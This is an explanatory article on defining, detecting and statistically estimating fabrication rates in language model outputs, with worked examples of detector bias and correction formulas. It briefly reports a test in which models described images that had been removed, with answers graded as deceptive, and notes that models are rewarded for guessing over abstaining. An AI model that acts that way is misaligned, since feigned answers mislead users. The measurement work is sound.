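# Relating fabricated content in language model outputs to features of the request

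## What counts as a fabrication, and what the rate is a rate of

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, a word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many business applications that summarise documents, draft letters or answer customers' questions. The output reads fluently whether or not it has any basis. A *fabrication* is invented content that a model presents as fact but that has no support in the supplied material or describes something that does not exist. For example, a user who asks for a court ruling on some point may get one with a plausible name, year and docket number that no court ever issued.

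Researchers and companies mostly use the wider word "hallucination". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation by one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also got three different wrong dates for his birthday. OpenAI's explanation is that a model learns regularities such as spelling from its training text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it cannot infer a rarely mentioned one from what else it has learned. Most tests of models also give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

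### Fabrications and their neighbours

OpenAI's definition takes in every plausible falsehood. Anyone who wants to find out why a model invents things needs a narrower one, and an example makes the boundaries easier to see. Suppose a company runs a service that answers questions about documents (the service is invented, and so are all its figures). An employee attaches a document and types a question. The application puts both into a *template*, a fixed text with gaps for the variable parts, and sends the result to a language model. One day the document is a supply contract governed by English law. It has eleven clauses, and clause 9 obliges the customer to give 30 days' notice and the supplier 90. Four sentences from the model's answers might look like this:

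| Sentence in the answer | In the contract? | True? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer must give 90 days' notice. | The figure is there, but for the supplier | No | Ordinary error |
| Clause 12 lets either side leave at once after a data breach. | There is no clause 12 | No | Fabrication |
| The master agreement dates from 2032. | Yes, as a misprint for 2023 | No | Faithful report of a wrong source |
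| English law allows six years for most claims for breach of contract. | No | Yes | Unsupported by the document, but true |

The last row causes the most trouble in practice, because a check against the contract alone will flag it. Whether it should count depends on what the sentence asserts. It is correct as a statement about English law, and the model did not invent it. Had the model written that *the contract* allows six years, it would have made up a term of the contract, even though the law does allow six years. It helps to give such sentences their own label, because counting them as fabrications raises the rate, and leaving them out without saying so hides the model's tendency to answer from outside the document.

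*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, uses a different classification, which separates hallucination from factuality. It judges factuality against an established outside source, and hallucination against what the model had access to, either the input ("intrinsic") or the training data ("extrinsic"). A false answer is then not a hallucination if it agrees with the training data, while a true answer can be one if it departs from the user's input. The scheme is coherent, but a company that rents its model cannot inspect the training data. Even Bang and colleagues had to approximate the training data by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assumed most advanced models had trained on.

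Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, instead sort errors by likely origin, with separate types for misremembered training data, wrong training data and fabrication. An investigator would most like to know an error's origin, but a single output seldom reveals it. A wrong birthday could be a garbled memory or a pure guess, though a guess is more likely if the model gives three different birthdays on three tries. For routine labelling, a checker can only compare the output with the supplied material and the outside world.

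### From a log to a failure rate

For each request, most applications log the text sent to the model, the settings, any attached documents, the model version and the output. A *request-level feature* is any property a request has before the model answers, such as the length of the input, the template, or the presence of a document. The length of the answer is not a request-level feature, because it is determined at the same time as any fabrication in the answer. A missing attachment can matter as much as one that is present. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes a test that used questions about images with the images removed. A grader classed 87% of the answers from the older model o3 as deceptive, against 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. A log that records attachments would let a team find such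 requests.

The *failure rate* is the number of fabrications found per claim, response or conversation turn, whichever unit is stated. The number found can differ from the true number because every detector (the lookup, classifier, grading model or person that labels the output) misses some fabrications and flags some sound statements. When the unit is the response or the turn, researchers usually count those with at least one fabrication, so a response with three counts once.

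### Claims, responses and turns

The invented service has two templates. One asks for a short answer, which comes to 5 factual claims; the other asks for a report, which comes to 40. Suppose that the model invents each claim with probability 0.5%, independently of the others, whichever template it gets. A claim is then free of fabrication with probability 0.995, and a response with *n* claims is free of it with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one fabrication is

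1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

which gives 2.5% for the short answer and 18.2% for the report. Measured by claims, the two templates perform identically. Measured by responses, one is about seven times as bad as the other.

Independence is a simplifying assumption that real outputs often violate. A model that makes up a study tends to make up its author, date and findings too. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 40,000 claims, of which 200 are fabrications, again 0.5%. If every fabrication is in a different report, 20% of reports contain one. If each affected report contains four, 5% of reports are affected. If five reports are entirely invented and the rest contain no fabrications, the figure is 0.5%. The claim-level rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't be converted into a response-level rate without knowing how the fabrications cluster.

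The claim is also the unit with the least clear boundaries. Someone has to decide whether "a 2019 trial in Bristol with 400 patients found no effect" is one claim or four, and the denominator depends on that decision. A response has clear boundaries, and a response-level rate is closer to what users experience, but it penalises long answers for being long.

A turn is a user's message together with everything the model produces before the user's next message. In the invented service, with one question and one answer, each turn contains one response. A turn can contain several responses if an application calls the model more than once for the same message, for example to draft an answer and then shorten it. A conversation can also contain several turns, which raises the chance that it includes a fabrication. If 0.5% of claims are fabricated, a turn of 5 claims has a 2.5% chance of containing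 a fabrication, and a conversation of ten such turns, with 50 claims in total, has a 22.2% chance. If the model invents a clause in the second turn and relies on it in the third and fourth, that counts as one fabrication or three, depending on the counting rule.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI published both kinds of rate in August 2025. It ran four models, with web browsing on, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access then extracted the factual claims and checked them; it agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. The chart that OpenAI printed gives these values:

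| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-4o's error rate was slightly higher than o3's when measured by claim and slightly lower when measured by response. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's by claim and 78% lower by response. These rates cover all factual errors, not only fabrications, and don't measure how many of the errors were fabricated.

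The two columns differ in which errors they count as well as in their unit. OpenAI counted minor and major errors among the claims, but only major ones among the responses. With 7.7 correct claims per response and 12.7% of claims incorrect, o3 made nearly 9 claims in an average response. If errors were independent, about 70% of its responses would contain at least one error, but OpenAI reported 22.0%. The same calculation gives roughly 29% for gpt-5-thinking, against a reported 4.8%. The reported rates are lower partly because they exclude minor errors and partly, no doubt, because errors cluster and responses vary in length. The published numbers are not enough to work out how much each contributes.

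These figures are now old, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) dates from November 2026. The latest figures on the same two measures appear to be those for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covered in December 2025. The trade site Aigazine reports from the card that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims at a rate of 0.8% and had a major error in 5.8% of responses. The 0.8% can't be compared with the 4.5% that OpenAI published for GPT-5 Thinking in August, because something in the measurement must have changed, perhaps the prompts, the grader or the definition of a claim. Aigazine gives new values of 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, where OpenAI had published 4.5% and 4.8% four months earlier, so one rate fell by three quarters and the other rose by half for what is nominally the same model.

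For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI switched to a sample of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measured how often the new model made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI expects the absolute rates to be much higher than those in production and warns readers not to treat them as production rates.

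Such a sample is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but it isn't quite neutral. *GPT 5.5*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes that the same kind of test for GPT-5.5 should slightly favour any new model, because it uses cases where an older model failed. The newsletter also notes that although OpenAI found individual claims from GPT-5.5 23% more likely to be correct, the model made many more claims, which raises the chance of at least one being false.

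Sometimes there is no number to compare. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the October 29 version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free plan, had higher factual error rates than its October 7 predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, but OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart.

### When the model declines to answer

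Researchers also have to decide whether the denominator includes replies in which a model says that it does not know or that the document does not contain the answer. Bang and colleagues put 5,000 short questions to each of 13 models and computed each model's hallucination rate only over the questions it attempted. On that basis, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-4o had similar rates, 48.4% and 45.2%. But Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so the share of all questions answered wrongly was about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o.

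A third denominator, the number of responses that were not correct, has caused confusion about a more recent model, GPT-5.5. According to the newsletter karozieminski, the model's widely quoted "hallucination rate" of 86% is the share of those responses in which it guessed wrong instead of abstaining. Its accuracy on the same test was 57%, so wrong answers make up about 37% of all responses. OpenAI's essay on hallucinations avoids the problem by printing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions side by side, and a team reporting on its own log can do the same.

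### Describing, predicting and explaining

Once a team has settled the definition, unit and denominator, it can compare the rate across kinds of request. The comparison can serve three purposes, which are easily confused. The first is to describe where the failures were. In last month's sample from the invented service, 18.2% of the reports contained a fabrication, compared with 2.5% of the short answers. The second is to predict the chance of a fabrication in the next response from what is known before the model answers. The template is a good predictor, and the team could use it to decide which answers a person should read first without knowing why reports fail more often, as long as users, documents and model stay roughly the same.

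Explaining the rate means stating how it would change if someone changed only the template. In this example, the probability of fabrication was 0.5% per claim under both templates, so the report template produced more responses with fabrications only because its responses contained more claims. The response-level figures alone would also fit a model that was more likely to fabricate each claim when writing a report. Switching everyone to short answers would lower the response-level rate to 2.5%, but an employee who still needed the 40 claims would ask eight short questions instead of one long one and have the same 18.2% chance of receiving at least one fabrication.

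## Detecting fabricated content in logged outputs

A busy service produces more outputs than anyone can read, so a team estimates the failure rate from a sample and leaves most of the checking to software. The team usually draws a random sample, skips the requests that call for no facts, splits the remaining outputs into claims, checks each claim, and has people audit some of the checks. An error at any step shifts the estimated rate. Errors that are more frequent for one kind of request than for another also create or hide a difference between the estimated rates for the two.

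### Drawing the sample

User complaints are the easiest evidence of fabrication to collect, but they give a poor estimate of how often it happens, because the team hears only from users who noticed a fabrication and reported it. Suppose that users of the invented document-question service complain about one in ten of the short answers that contain a fabrication, but only about one in fifty of the affected reports, since few people check all 40 claims in a report. The team then receives complaints about 0.25% of short answers and 0.36% of reports, while the true fabrication rates are 2.5% and 18.2%. The true rates differ by a factor of about seven, but the complaint rates differ by a factor of less than 1.5. Complaints are still useful as a source of examples to investigate.

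In a random sample, every logged output has a known chance of selection, whether or not anyone noticed a problem. A simple random sample represents requests roughly in proportion to their traffic, so a template with 2% of the traffic supplies only about 20 of 1,000 outputs. To compare templates, a team can draw the same number of outputs from each, then weight each template's fabrication rate by its share of traffic to compute the overall rate.

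### From requests to claims

A detector that looks for evidence behind each line will raise false alarms on a poem, because a request for a poem doesn't call for facts. *Token-Level Truth*, a blog post from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes a small classifier that predicts from the request whether the answer needs checking. It takes about 12 milliseconds and was right for 96.4% of its validation examples. In the workloads vLLM describes, about 35% of requests need no check.

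Skipping requests that a classifier labels as needing no check changes the denominator of the fabrication rate. If 1% of all responses contain a fabrication and the skipped 35% contain none, the rate among the rest is 1.54%. The classifier can also skip requests that should be checked. vLLM's examples of requests that need no check include debugging code, yet models often invent the names of software packages. A team can find these mistakes by reading a few of the skipped outputs.

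The next step is to split each output into claims, usually with another language model. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to list every checkable claim so that each makes sense without the rest of the answer, and another that tells a model to check a single claim at a time. For example, "It is 30 days" has to become "The customer's notice period is 30 days" before anyone can check it. This rewriting introduces errors too. If the splitting model drops a claim, a fabrication may go undetected, and if it adds a wrong clause number, the error is wrongly attributed to the answering model.

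*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives some evidence that checking a text in parts helps. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker they tested. On summaries of news articles, a single model that read each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones, while the checker, which also examines the parts, caught 33. But the checker was too strict on claims from Wikipedia, where it accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the single model.

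### Four kinds of detector

Each kind of detector has its own blind spots:

| Detector | Fabrications it misses | Sound content it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Existence lookup | A real source that does not support the claim | Real items missing from the database |
| Comparison with the supplied document | Inventions that happen to match the document's wording | True statements from outside the document; loose paraphrases |
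| Grading model with web search | Inventions that web pages repeat | True facts that the search does not find |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Inventions that the model repeats every time | Sound answers that vary for good reason |

Looking up whether an item exists works well for citations, web addresses and package names. It takes little effort, but it can raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five citation checkers on 104 hand-checked references from three documents. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 bad references and wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real ones. RefChecker caught the most bad references but flagged 36 real ones, while HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest real references but missed 15 bad ones. The causes of these errors included mistakes in reading references out of PDF files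 and gaps in the databases. The test was small, but it supports the more cautious procedure in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature. That study used a database search only to narrow down the candidates, and it called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the reference contained demonstrably false details.

A web address that fails to open may be invented, or it may belong to a real page that has gone offline. To distinguish the two, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, for every address that failed to open. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of addresses failed to open. Of all addresses, 6.6% failed but had an archived copy, so they were once real pages, and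 3.5% failed and had no copy. Many publishers' sites block automated requests, so the researchers did not count a refusal of access as a failure. They call their rates lower bounds, but counting real pages that were never archived as hallucinated raises the rates. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar test and treats addresses that neither open nor have an archived copy as likely, but not certain, to be invented.

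A flawed lookup can inflate the measured rate of invented package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) first compared the names in nearly 200,000 pieces of generated code with package lists from 2025. When Churilov switched to live registries and removed other false alarms, each model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 296 of the 1,394 names first counted as invented were false alarms. Of these, 189 were correct import statements for packages that install under another name, and 51 named packages that already existed when the model wrote the code. A late lookup, however, would have missed 25 of the 2,282 names that really were invented, because someone registered them within about six months.

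An item that exists may still be the wrong one. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a citation framework that separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim, and a lookup can establish only whether it exists. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the package names their system flagged were already in Python's registry as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a simple existence check would have missed them.

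### Comparison with the supplied document

When a request includes a document, a detector can check each claim in the output against that document. In the invented service, this check would catch the non-existent clause 12 but also flag the true statement about English law.

Either a grading model or a much smaller model trained for the purpose can make the comparison. vLLM reports that its small models take 76 to 162 milliseconds per response, while GPT-4 as the grader takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents. These are the developer's own figures, and GPT-4 is now an old model. One of the small models marks the unsupported words in an answer. Used alone, it missed nearly half of the fabrications, and about a third of its flags were false. vLLM therefore adds a model that checks each marked passage against the document again and discards the flag if the document supports the passage.

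Larger checkers make many mistakes too. Hobbs and Hinson tested their checker on a public set of 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It scored 79.5%, level with the best published model. The score is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

Two checkers can also disagree widely about the same material. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. A small checking model flagged 28.8% of them as unsupported and a grading model flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. The paper concludes that these measurements cannot identify the true rate. Finance had the highest rate under both models, and the paper suggests that differences between domains may therefore be more reliable than the overall level. But finance could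 also have ranked highest because both models found financial claims harder to check.

### Grading with web search

If there is no document, a grading model can search the web for evidence. OpenAI used this method for its ChatGPT figures. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports a small audit of a grader that worked from Wikipedia and web pages. When the grader judged that a claim was supported or that the evidence was insufficient, human experts agreed 87.9% to 93.9% of the time. They agreed less often when it judged a claim refuted. The experts saw the same extracts as the grader, so the audit tested how well the grader read the evidence, not whether a better search would have found more.

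Fabrications are hard to confirm with this method because web pages rarely contradict them. If a model invents a clinical trial, no page states that the trial never took place. The search finds nothing, just as it might for a real but obscure trial. A web search also can't establish what a private contract contains. Searching and reading take more work than simpler lookups, so it makes sense to run those first.

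### Agreement between repeated answers

A detector can also work without outside evidence, by sending the same request to the model several times and measuring how much the answers differ. Wide disagreement, as with Kalai's three birthdays, suggests guessing. *Semantic entropy*, a well-known version, groups the answers by meaning and gives a high score when they spread over many groups. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. The method fails when the model invents the same thing every time, which does happen. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models in the study had invented.

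*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared semantic entropy and other detectors with a very simple rival, the length of the answer. Its researchers used three sets of short-answer questions and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages over the three sets were:

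| Score used to detect wrong answers | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model's own words were) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Average length beat two of the three elaborate methods for Mistral and none of them for Llama. It came close to these methods but mostly stayed below the best of them. The result is for short answers from small models and may not hold for long reports from current ones.

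The study also found that ROUGE, which many researchers had used to label answers in earlier evaluations, marked long answers as hallucinations whether or not they were correct. ROUGE counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently fell below the usual threshold. Any detector that tracked length therefore scored well. On one set of questions, perplexity scored 0.852 for Mistral with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from a grading model. When the researchers repeated sentences in the answers without adding any content, the 0.852 score rose to 0.964.

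A detector that partly measures length will flag more fabrications in long answers, whether or not they contain more. This is a serious problem for a team comparing kinds of request, because some kinds get longer answers than others.

### Auditing the detector

To measure a detector's errors, people label a sample of outputs by hand, without seeing the detector's verdicts, and compare the two. The sample has to include outputs that the detector passed, because any fabrications it missed will be among them. Human labels are also imperfect, but they are usually more consistent. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which concerns numbers in papers written by AI research agents, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The kappa between a grading model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the human labels was only 0.55. The paper recommends using a fixed, rule-based checker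 for the claims it can certify, then a model to sort the rest for human review.

The audit yields two numbers. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of outputs with a fabrication that the detector flags. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of outputs without one that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, flags come from two groups: outputs with a fabrication, which are a share *p* of the total, and sound outputs, which make up the remaining 1 − *p*. So

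observed rate = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. That paper counts a correct answer as the positive result, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in its version.

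When fabrications are rare, a checker's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity, because nearly every output is sound and could be wrongly flagged. Hobbs and Hinson's checker caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and accepted 81.9% of supported ones, averaged over the test's eleven datasets. At those rates, it would flag 18.7% of claims in a log where 1% were unsupported, and 19.3% in a log where 2% were. Real logs probably contain many claims that are easier to check than those in the test, but the example shows how false alarms can hide a doubling of the true rate.

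### When the detector's errors depend on length

The correction works only if Se and Sp are accurate for the requests it is applied to. Suppose the invented service runs a pilot in which each answer makes two claims, and each claim has a 0.5% chance of being fabricated. About 1% of answers then contain a fabrication, whether the employee attaches a two-page letter or a 90-page contract. The detector compares each answer with the document and catches 80% of fabrications in both cases. But in a long document it more often misses the passage that supports a sound answer, so it wrongly flags more sound answers.

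| | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fabrications caught, share of all answers | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| False alarms, share of all answers | 0.495% | 1.98% |
| Rate that the detector reports | 1.30% | 2.78% |

The reported rate more than doubles for long requests, but the whole difference comes from the detector. A larger sample would not remove it, and would make the team more certain that the true rates differ when they do not.

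Correcting both groups with one overall specificity widens the false difference between them. If half of the requests are long, the overall specificity is 0.9875. The formula then gives 0.06% for short requests and 1.94% for long ones, a ratio of about 34. With each group's own specificity, it gives 1% for both.

Detectors seem to perform worse on long documents. Hobbs and Hinson report that two commercial models fell from about 80% balanced accuracy on documents of under 200 words to between 74% and 75% at 800 words or more. The length bands contain different mixtures of datasets, so length may not be the cause. Results varied more between datasets than between length bands. One of the two models accepted 97.7% of the supported claims about interview transcripts but only 70.1% of those in expert answers.

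A detector can also be less specific on long answers, because each additional claim is another chance for a false positive. Suppose that it wrongly flags 0.5% of sound claims, and that one flagged claim is enough to flag the response. In a log without any fabrications, it would flag 2.5% of the service's short answers and 18.2% of its reports. A perfect detector would flag the same percentages if the model fabricated 0.5% of its claims.

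Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses real data to show the danger of a shared correction. Fiedler had grading models mark two models' answers to exam questions. For one grader on the biology questions, Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every error. On the biology questions, a correction that used the same Se and Sp for both models confidently identified the wrong model as more accurate. The same algebra applies to comparisons between kinds of request, so a detector needs validation within each slice that the team wants to compare.

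### How many hand labels each slice needs

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. With fabrication as the positive result, it is

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where *o* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of outputs that the detector checked, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled outputs without and with a fabrication. At a true rate of 1%, (1 − *p*)² is nearly 1 and *p*² is 0.0001, so most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide, which is far too wide for a rate near 1%.

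Suppose that the team in the pilot wants to know each slice's rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, and that the detector has already checked a very large log. The approximate numbers of hand labels are:

| Method | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone, no detector | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| Correction formula | 1,590 | 5,300 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | 780 | 1,180 |
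| Separate samples of flagged and passed answers | 400 | 490 |

For long requests, using the detector with the correction formula is worse than not using the detector, since the team could get the same precision just by labelling 1,520 answers. The formula needs a very precise estimate of specificity because any error in that estimate directly affects the result.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it with the correction for sensitivity and specificity: it uses the hand labels to remove the detector's average bias. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes PPI++ as a refinement that adjusts how much weight the detector's labels get. In the form that Fiedler gives,

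estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the hand-labelled sample)

Suppose people find fabrications in 1.3% of a sample of responses to long requests, and the detector flags 3.3% of that sample but 2.78% of the responses to all long requests. The sample probably contains slightly too many fabrications by chance, so the estimate should be lower than 1.3%. With λ at 0.29, about the best value here, the estimate is 1.15%. If the detector were useless, the best λ would be 0 and the estimate would stay at the hand-labelled rate of 1.3%.

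Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the hand-labelled sample has a different make-up from the log, while the correction formula stays valid as long as sensitivity and specificity do not change. Hand-labelling a random sample from each slice satisfies both conditions.

The method that needs the fewest labels is to label random samples of the flagged and the passed answers separately, then weight each sample's fabrication rate by its group's share of the slice. For long requests, this takes at least 110 or so flagged answers and 380 passed ones. If the true overall rate is 1%, fewer than one of the 380 passed answers would contain a fabrication on average, so labeling a few hundred more would give a safer estimate.

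A team that only wants to know whether specificity differs between short and long requests needs about 860 sound answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in this example. Each further comparison requires more labels. Two templates, each with short and long requests, make four slices, which need 2,000 to 6,000 labels in total at 500 to 1,500 per slice.

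## Finding fabrications that recur

A detector labels each output separately, so a list of 50 flagged answers may contain 50 unrelated inventions or the same one 50 times. A *recurring fabrication* is an invented item that appears in the same or nearly the same form in outputs to separate requests. It is more useful to investigators than a single case because they can compare the requests that produced it and write a specific check for it.

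To find recurring fabrications, a team extracts the invented item from each flagged output and converts variants of the same item to a single form. The team then counts exact repeats and groups near-duplicates. A person reads and names each group, and the team writes a detector for each group.

### Extracting and normalising the item

The item to extract is the smallest piece of text that the model made up, such as a title, a figure or the name of a software package. Extracting it can be difficult. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) counted the package names that models invent when they write code. Install commands, which state package names outright, appeared in only 7% of the outputs. Import statements name modules, whose names can differ from those of their packages. The researchers therefore also asked each model, in two ways, which packages it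 needed.

Normalisation then converts different forms of the same item into one:

| Invented item | Convert to one form | Compare near-duplicates by |
|---|---|---|
| Python package name | Lower case; treat hyphens, underscores and dots alike | Number of characters that differ |
| Citation | Title only, in lower case, without punctuation | Shared words |
| Figure | Same unit and scale, together with what it measures | Exact value only |
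| Quotation | Remove quotation marks and ellipses | Shared runs of words |
| Claim in free wording | A sentence that makes sense alone | Meaning |

A mistake in checking whether an item exists can make a real item look like a recurring fabrication, because the mistake repeats every time the item appears. For example, Python's standard library modules come with the language, so a check against the package registry may not find them. According to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting them as invented packages would have raised the average fabrication rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

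Churilov's corrections show that real names mistaken for fabrications are concentrated among the most frequent items. Correct import names made up only 2% of the candidate Python fabrications (54 of 2,299), but 21% of those that all five models had seemed to invent (26 of 121). Similarly, the name "pil" accounted for 36 of the 179 flags in Raj and Sahu's test, although Python's registry contains a package of that name. A team should therefore check by hand whether its most frequent items are fabricated before it investigates them.

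### Grouping near-duplicates

Counting exact matches misses fabrications that recur with small changes in wording. Suppose that the invented document-question service cites three guides that do not exist: *Notice Periods in Supply Contracts*, *Notice Periods in Commercial Supply Contracts* and *Termination Periods in Supply Contracts*. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of text overlap, is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. It is 5/6, or 0.83, for the first and second titles and 4/6, or 0.67, for the first and third. With a threshold of 0.8, the first two titles form a group and the third stays separate.

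The threshold for matching a citation to a real publication can greatly change how many citations count as fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared 69,557 citations from ten models with three databases of real publications. Each citation got a score out of 100 for its best match, based mainly on how much the titles overlapped. Naser counted citations scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which came to 42% of the total. A threshold of 65 would have given 17%. A model with web search judged 71 of 75 citations from between the two thresholds to be real, so the higher threshold mostly added real papers to the hallucinated count.

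For short names, the usual measure is edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. It becomes less informative as the number of names to compare against grows. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names that all five models invented were within two edits of a registered package, but the two registries hold about five million names, so many of these matches could be due to chance. Churilov therefore used a distance of one, which matched 54 names.

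Claims that can be worded in many ways need to be compared by meaning. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings can group "either side may leave after a data breach" with "the parties can terminate if data is lost", although the two share only one word. However, "30 days' notice" and "90 days' notice" also have similar embeddings, so figures need to be compared exactly.

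Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counting two answers as the same only if each follows from the other. A model has to check this pair by pair, and 2,000 items make almost two million pairs, so it makes sense to pick out likely pairs with embeddings first.

The team also has to decide which part of an item to compare. Rao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models gave inconsistent author lists for invented references. Comparing whole references would count each version as a new fabrication, while comparing only titles would group the versions together.

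### From a group to a fixed detector

A person has to read the groups because the wording may not show what the failures have in common. In the invented service, one group of answers cites clause 12 of contracts with eleven clauses, and another cites clause 9 of contracts with eight. A text comparison keeps the two groups apart, but a reader can see that both cite a clause number one higher than the contract's last. The reader merges them, names the failure "clause past the end" and writes down what counts as a case. The reader may also have to split a group, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, software may put all three together even though A and C have little in common.

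The next step is to build a detector from the written definition. For this failure, a short program can compare each clause number in the answer with the highest one in the document. Other failures need a grading model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI search outputs for new kinds of misbehaviour, add them to a list and finalise a grading prompt for each before measuring its rate. If the prompt changed between measurements, the measured rate could change even if the model's behaviour did not.

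A list of known fabrications can also be used to detect them. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for a biography of himself and marked the errors. Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made none. He then gave five grading models the full list of errors and asked which ones each biography contained. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found, ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The best grader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, found 87.5% of the errors, and 99% of its flags were correct. However, the test was fairly easy because the list came from the same biographies, and the method cannot find fabrications that are not on the list.

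### Retries, coincidences and common phrases

Suppose that the invented service handles 200,000 requests a month. The team runs the new detector on last month's whole log and finds 140 answers that cite a clause past the end:

| What the team counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers | 140 |
| Requests, with retries merged | 96 |
| Employees | 41 |
| Documents | 9 |

A retry here means the same employee sent nearly the same question about the same document within an hour. People are more likely to retry when an answer looks wrong, so counting every retry exaggerates how common the failure is. The remaining 96 requests came from 41 employees, so one persistent user can't account for them all. But they concern only nine documents, so the team should look at those documents first and not treat the 96 requests as independent evidence.

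A random sample of 1,000 answers would probably have missed this pattern. It would have had about a 50% chance of containing any of the 140, and a 16% chance of containing two or more. It is therefore worth searching the whole log for any fabrication found in a sample.

Some repeats are coincidences. If *k* inventions each take one of *V* equally likely values, the expected number of matching pairs is

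*k*(*k* − 1) / 2*V*

Twenty invented years drawn at random from ten plausible ones would contain 19 matching pairs on average, compared with 0.02 for twenty invented case names drawn from 10,000. Models produce some values more often than others, so matches are more common than these averages suggest.

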